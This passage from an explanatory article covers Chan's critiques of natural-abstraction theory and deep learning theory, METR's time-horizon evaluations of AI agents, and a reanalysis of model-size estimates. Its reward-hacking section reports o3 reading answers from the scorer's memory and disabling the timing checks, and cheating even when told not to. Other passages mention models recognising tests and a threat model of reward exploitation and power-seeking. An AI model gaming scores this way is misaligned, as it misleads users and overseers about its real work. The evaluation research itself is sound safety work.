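The theory measured how much information two minds share but did not account for how they encode it. For example, a one-way permutation scrambles a message in a way that is easy to perform but practically impossible to undo. The result contains all the information in the original, but a reader can do nothing with it. Two minds could have "the same" abstractions in this sense and be unable to understand each other, which would remove most of the benefit for alignment. Wentworth agreed entirely and said he had mainly been working on this problem for the past month.

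The definitions also depended on how one divides a system into variables. For example, two particles might lie on a line, with their midpoint between one and two metres to the left or right of zero and their separation an independent quantity of less than a metre. Both particles are then always on the same side of zero, so one can infer from either particle's position which side the other is on. Physicists describe such a system either by the two positions or by the midpoint and separation, but the midpoint and separation are independent, so the second description has no redundant information.

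Wentworth disagreed. He argued that physics is local, and that this gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, since nobody's senses deliver data that mix five distant patches of space. He also argued that changing the description within a small patch should make no difference. One of the post's authors replied that it seems perfectly reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, though this mixes all of them, and that many small local changes can add up to a global one. The exchange did not settle the matter, because locality rules out bizarre descriptions but the two-particle case involves an ordinary one.

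A third objection was that the theorems concerned infinite limits, while useful abstractions apply at finite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out every trace of it by the time you reach another galaxy, so the infinite limit would discard the concept the theory was supposed to explain. Wentworth conceded this too, and added later in the discussion that the finite case had proved harder than he expected.

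Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reached the same objection in a separate review, after questioning Wentworth at length. He had studied a related theorem about what information survives when each variable is repeatedly redrawn given all the others. The theorem applied only to infinitely many variables, and Soares had an example in which the infinite case was not the limit of the finite ones. He wanted to understand concepts such as "window", and there are only finitely many windows. Soares considered the flaw fatal to the theorem as it stood but thought someone might repair it.

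No theorem showed that abstractions are discrete or low-dimensional, either. The mathematics defined all the redundant information together, without separating, for example, a gear's speed from its temperature. Wentworth had once said it was "basically proven" that a short summary captures what matters far away in most physical systems. He now said he had been overexcited, and that the step from deterministic constraints to short summaries was arguably false in general.

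Soares found a similar gap in the programme's other main result, the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which Lang had formalised. If a small summary captures everything that a large, sparsely connected system reveals about its underlying parameters, then most of the system follows a probability distribution from the exponential family, which includes the bell curve and is easy to work with. Soares objected that the existence of the small summary was what needed explaining, so the theorem came close to assuming its conclusion. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap and that he had not been giving it enough attention.

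Finally, almost two years after announcing the project, Wentworth had published no major experiments. He called the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim and had developed the theory to test it. In April, September and December 2021, he expected to run experiments soon. His attempt to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, basically failed, and his attempt in an image-generating network worked quite well, but he had not written up either. Jenner and colleagues sketched an experiment that would repeatedly redraw the pixels in images of handwritten digits and check whether the identity of the digit survives.

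Wentworth replied that he ran experiments to learn quickly, not to produce a defensible proof, and that adding formality before finding the right formalism wastes effort. He also pointed out that interpretability researchers had successfully interpreted circuits mainly when the circuits were very small, citing the waves in the modular-addition network. That is a fair criticism of Chan's other work, but it doesn't show that the theory of abstractions does better on large networks.

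Chan had given general advice on this subject two months before the critique, in "Touch reality as soon as possible". He wrote that new machine learning researchers tend either to make too little contact with reality or to be too reluctant to form detailed models of how things work. He associated the first mistake with people from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and the second with academia and industry. To avoid the first, he advised getting evidence early, before building a long chain of reasoning on an untested assumption.

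One of the three authors later wrote that they stood by the objections but regretted not making clearer how much less optimistic they were than Wentworth. The author also thought that people were discussing natural abstractions less, partly because their attention had shifted to evaluations and other new directions.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell introduced a framework that deals with approximation in *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023). Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use it to ask when one mind can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. For two observations X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

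- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. It can be measured from either chunk alone, and once it is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about the other.

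The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. All the information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through the mediator. X₁ and X₂ each determine a redundant latent on their own, so the latent consists of shared information and the mediator must contain it.

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, both of which are mediators. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. Conversely, if Alice's latent is a function of every mediator Bob could use, it is natural. This is because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two, so each must determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

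Small violations of the conditions cause only small errors in the translation. In a worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The result doesn't rely on an infinite limit, so it answers the third objection for systems that have an approximate natural latent.

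The other objections still stand. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, which leaves the two-particle problem unsolved. They guarantee that one latent is a function of another, but that function may be hard to compute, so a one-way permutation is still a counterexample to useful translation. The theorem also doesn't pick out separate concepts. If every patch of a gear reveals both speed and temperature, the natural latent has to contain both, and any reversible mixture of the two would work equally well. Wentworth and Lorell also say that natural latents don't always exist.

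A reader also pointed out that no single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" fails the redundancy condition at the level of atoms. Wentworth agreed that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most day-to-day abstractions and called the question an active topic. He wanted a condition based on recognising the dog from most small random samples of its atoms, but the obvious version did not work.

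Progress since then has mostly been mathematical. A latent is called stochastic if it includes randomness of its own, such as a correct label with noise attached. In the post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell argued that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, there is also one without the added randomness that is nearly as good. Researchers can look for stochastic latents in a dataset fairly easily, by searching for three variables each of which mediates between the other two, and with this result they would know what to compute when they find such a triple.

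Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in the argument. In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell released a new proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It shows that the errors grow by at most a factor of 1,771. Contributors soon reduced the factor to 96 and extended the result to more than two observations. The smallest possible factor is probably close to 2, and a bound of 96 may be too loose to help much with real data.

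As evidence that minds converge on the same concepts, Wentworth and Lorell cite babies, who learn words from a handful of examples, and research finding similar representations in different neural networks. This supports some form of universality but doesn't test whether the shared concepts are natural latents, the experiment Jenner and colleagues had asked for. *Condensation* describes Sam Eisenstat's rival account of concept formation, which has similar aims and starts from the question of how to encode information efficiently.

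### Deep learning theory

Chan applied a similar standard to academic theory in a series of posts in April 2026. In *Quick Paper Review*, he assessed *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon and colleagues. They describe an emerging field called learning mechanics, which uses coarse statistics to study the course of training and aims to predict average behaviour accurately. Their evidence includes simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, results for infinitely wide networks, scaling laws (the regular relationships between a network's loss, its size and the amount of training data), and signs that different networks learn similar representations.

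Chan thought the paper made a better case that *some* theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. The main practical success was a set of rules for adjusting training settings as a network grows, and he noted that engineers could find such rules by experiment or from simple toy models. Engineers he had talked to said that academic theory had not helped them train large language models. Learning mechanics also isn't meant to explain the algorithm inside any particular network, so even complete success would leave out what an auditor most needs to know. He still recommended the paper to interpretability researchers and praised how clearly it sets out its case.

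A reader objected that the failure was informative, because if sophisticated theories of the learning process had not explained language models, this suggested that the explanation lay in the structure of the data. Chan replied that theory in 2016 was also sophisticated and also failed, and that experiments that year had already shown that the data must matter. He argued that much simpler work had achieved more. Toy models of superposition led to sparse autoencoders, and at least one leading AI company uses variants of these in production. If theories of learning had been so unhelpful, he saw no reason to expect a theory of data to do better, or to assume that an adequate explanation exists. He added that the learner must matter too, since a rock cannot generalise from any amount of data.

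His next post was about the 2016 experiments. Theorists at the time wanted to prove generalisation bounds, which limit the gap between training loss and test loss based on how complex the class of models is. One standard measure of complexity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. By such measures, a network with 100,000 parameters should have memorised its training data and learned nothing useful. Yet networks with tens of millions of parameters were beating every other method at recognising images. Theorists hoped to find another measure by which trained networks were simple.

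Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on randomly assigned labels, and the networks memorised them without needing many more training steps than usual. One reached 95.2% training accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The same kind of network, trained the same way on the true labels, generalised well. A measure that depends only on the kind of network and the training method has the same value in both cases, so it cannot explain why only one generalises.

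Chan wrote that this paper "arguably killed" classical deep learning theory, though he admitted in the next sentence that he was exaggerating. A reader noted that theorists already knew of two frameworks that avoid the result by letting the bound depend on which solution the network finds. On that view, the experiments ruled out the popular complexity measures but not the theory as a whole.

Chan wanted much more investment in theory, but thought any approach claiming to explain large parts of deep learning should either offer a clear insight that the older theory lacked or produce interesting experimental results. He thought singular learning theory, which studies learning through the geometry of the loss, offered such an insight. Its researchers had recognised that the older theory used the wrong notion of generalisation and overlooked degeneracy, which means that many different settings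 of the weights can give the same loss. He said he had not kept up with their recent work. A theorist in the discussion replied that these insights were older than singular learning theory and mostly had nothing to do with singularities.

The same theorist accused Chan of lumping different theories together. The neural tangent kernel, a well-known approach, treats a very wide network as if training barely changed its internal features, while mean-field theory allows them to change. The theorist said that mean-field theory reproduces the generalising algorithm for modular addition and that the kernel approach does not, although part of the work behind these claims was still unpublished.

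After further conversation and reading, Chan published "Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory", which traces the history of the mean-field work. He said he was slightly more positive, at least about that line of research. Modular addition is a sensible place for such a theory to start, because researchers already know much of what the trained network computes and can check the theory's predictions against it.

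## Measuring AI agents at ARC Evals and METR

A capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do, without trying to explain how the network does it. Testers give the system a set of tasks and score the results. A score of 40% is hard to interpret on its own, because the tasks might be trivial for a person or nearly impossible, so evaluators often collect baselines, which are people's attempts at the same tasks.

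Chan took part in one such comparison at Redwood Research. Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, tested people and models at this on the same collection of web text. Sixty people guessed the next token correctly 29% of the time on average, against 56% for GPT-3, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. A commonly cited estimate had put people well ahead of GPT-3, but it used different texts for people and the model and extrapolated far beyond its data. Practice didn't help much, as seven people who made more than 500 guesses each still scored between 26% and 32%. The gap between people and models narrowed considerably on tokens that were whole words, so some of it may arise because people are unfamiliar with how models split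 up text.

At ARC Evals, Chan worked on tests of whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it act, such as a command line. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) found that four simple agents could complete only the easiest of 12 such tasks, but warned that the tests could not rule out these abilities in the next generation of models.

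### Timing people on the same tasks

METR then built two task collections with human baselines, and Chan co-authored the papers on both. Wijk and colleagues (2024) created RE-Bench, which has seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering, such as making code run as fast as possible. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Given two hours in total per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts gained more from extra time: they were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agent when both had 32 hours, spread over several attempts.

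HCAST, by Rein and colleagues (2025), has 189 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Skilled people made 563 attempts at the tasks, totaling more than 1,500 hours, under the same conditions as the agents. Agents succeeded 70–80% of the time on tasks that took people less than an hour, and less than 20% on tasks that took more than four hours.

### From timed attempts to a time horizon

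The HCAST result suggests using human working time as a scale of difficulty. On this scale, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's time horizon as the time skilled humans need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Chan is listed last among the paper's 26 authors.

They combined RE-Bench and 97 HCAST tasks with 66 new ones that take a person between one and 30 seconds, short enough to measure models as old as GPT-2. One of the short tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A long one is to write code that makes a financial testing tool 30 times faster, which takes a person about eight hours. The people who set the baselines averaged about five years of relevant experience. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, except for 21 tasks that had no baseline,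 whose lengths researchers estimated.

Each agent attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if it reached a score typical of a capable person, and then fitted a logistic curve for each agent:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

t is the task's length, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the probability is 50%. The table shows two imaginary agents, both with a one-hour horizon.

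| Task length for a person | Success if β = 1 | Success if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 73% | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 27% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 12% | 23% |

The first agent succeeds 80% of the time on 23-minute tasks, and the second does so only on 12-minute tasks. Real models were closer to the second, since their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

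Finally, the researchers plotted each model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale the points lay close to a straight line, which means exponential growth. The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers trusted this rate more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction and barely changes the slope.

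The o3 model was already above the line, and later measurements also point to faster growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A seven-month doubling multiplies the horizon by 3.3 over a year, and a 131-day doubling by 6.9. The 2025 paper extrapolated to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

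### What the horizon leaves uncertain

Thomas Kwa published a list of the method's limitations through METR (2026) in January, because he thought many people overstated its precision. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for five hours, since agents usually finish a task much faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter task, since some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. Even the 50% horizon is a rough estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR put it at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

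The human times are another source of error. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it, and the agents' performance matched the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor an hour might therefore take someone who knows the code 3 to 12 minutes. METR also discards failed human attempts, although a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than that. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including these failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, which supports METR's view that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. However, most of the longest tasks have no human baselines, and Kwa acknowledged that consistent errors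 in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

Another assumption is that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian, dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving series of models would seem to speed up while crossing the two-to-30-minute range. This can't explain growth since o3, whose 110-minute horizon was already beyond that range.

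The shape of the curve matters even more for forecasts and for high success rates. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the task data, found that four growth curves, some exponential and some not, fit equally well but gave very different forecasts. It also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because METR had not modelled how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Kwa had already described the 80% figure as something of an afterthought. The curve used to calculate it has only two adjustable numbers, so an agent that improves on long tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. He recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one, and called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught".

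The most important dispute is over how well the tasks represent real work. METR's tasks need clear goals so that they can be scored automatically, and most are self-contained, while months-long human projects usually involve other people. Kwa reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard software benchmark.

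Kwa and colleagues had tried to check this in 2025 by rating their tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that the trend carries over, though even the messier tasks had automatic scoring. METR's November 2026 update also added tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

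Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam obtained the extrapolated horizons by converting scores on a different index into METR horizons, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The gap still suggests that people should not read a benchmark horizon as the length of project a company can delegate.

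### Reward hacking

An agent can also get a high score without doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model instead wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory, returned it, and disabled the mechanism the scorer needed to measure the time accurately.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually did it in every run. One likely reason is that agents could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. RE-Bench's tasks were also harder, and the agents ran in a different software setup, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The true rates may be higher, because each of METR's two ways of finding suspicious runs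 missed cases that the other caught. METR excludes the successful hacks it finds from its capability results, but any it misses would make an agent look more capable than it is.

The model often seemed to know that it was breaking the rules. After it produced the plan for the graphics program, METR asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and the model answered "no" each time. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the instructions presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, though METR noted that the scenario was somewhat contrived and the model might have recognised this. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one case of a person cheating in a similar way.

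In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argued that highly capable models trained with methods like today's could learn to exploit errors in the reward while taking account of what their overseers would notice. Such models could also acquire goals that carry over to situations unlike their training, and seek power as a means to those goals.

The o3 results are good evidence that models exploit scoring errors even when they can recognise that users don't want this. They are much weaker evidence about lasting goals or power-seeking. o3 also made little attempt to hide what it did. It often described its plan openly, and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. METR mainly worried that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they might teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. METR suggested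 fixing the flaw in the scoring function instead.

### Chan's views on evaluations

In "Behavioral and mechanistic definitions", a February 2023 post, Chan distinguished between defining a term by what a system observably does and defining it by how the system works internally. Discussions get confused when people use the same word in both senses. For example, o3's actions show reward hacking in the behavioural sense, but they don't show whether the network contains anything like an intention to deceive. Causal scrubbing and related methods are not yet good enough to determine this for a large model.

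Behavioural tests may also underestimate a model if the testers don't draw out its full abilities. In the 2023 autonomy report, Chan and co-authors expected that further training of existing models could produce much more competent agents, even if it didn't target the tested abilities. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A study listed in METR's *Notes* in November 2026 found that recent models are increasingly able to tell evaluations of alignment from evaluations of capability, often because the setting looks fake.

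Despite these limits, many leading AI developers have promised to base their safeguards on measurements of specific capabilities, which the time-horizon paper gives as a reason for better benchmarks. Chan was working on safety standards in September 2023, when he published *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals*, a list of nine other projects he thought worthwhile. They included ambitious interpretability and bringing senior academics into the field. As a new manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, Chan wrote in a comment that he was working full time on governance instead of technical alignment research, and that he wanted to fund work that would allow more time for alignment.

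Looking back in late 2024, Chan thought he had undervalued METR's resources and how much he could do there. He would have replaced the project on senior academics with one on policy work through governments' AI safety institutes. He said that in 2022 people had expected advanced AI to take longer and had thought about safety more conceptually, but by 2024 many of those questions had become empirical. He attributed this partly to the rise of dangerous-capability evaluations in 2023, in which researchers could sometimes get evidence just by pasting a prompt into a chatbot.

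### Checking a claim about GPT-5.5

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, April 2026) used an evaluation to estimate the number of parameters in models whose sizes companies keep secret. A network can store only a limited number of facts per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts must be larger. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, tested 89 open models of known size, and fitted a line relating their scores to the logarithm of their size. Extending the line gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, about six times the size of the largest model used to fit the line.

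Chan and Benjamin Sturgeon reran the analysis and found two main problems, which they describe in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026). The first was in the scoring. Wrong answers lost points, so a model that guessed badly could have a negative score on a tier. Li's paper said that negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess wrongly more often than they decline to answer. Inflating their scores made size seem to matter less than it does, so the line matched high scores to enormous models. On the original line, scoring five percentage points higher more than doubles a model's estimated size, but with the scoring corrected, it raises the estimate by about half.

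The second problem was that roughly a tenth of the questions, mostly hard ones, were ambiguous or had wrong answers. A quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two well-cited people. Another question asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh, and newer surveys had changed the answer.

Fixing both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan did not consider this figure reliable either, and presented it as evidence of how much the method depends on such choices. A reader questioned whether removing the floor at zero was really a correction, since it made the line fit the open models less well. But a better fit to the open models doesn't necessarily mean better estimates for the closed ones. Sturgeon and Chan had also tried a milder penalty for wrong answers,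 which fitted the open models better than Li's version did but gave sizes for the closed models that seemed too low.

Li replied that an AI agent and Claude Code had generated the paper, code and dataset in about four days, and he accepted the criticisms of their quality. Across a dozen combinations of scoring rules and open models, his estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Another of his findings held up in all of Sturgeon and Chan's checks, namely that among open models of the same size, newer ones do not store a larger number of obscure facts than older ones.
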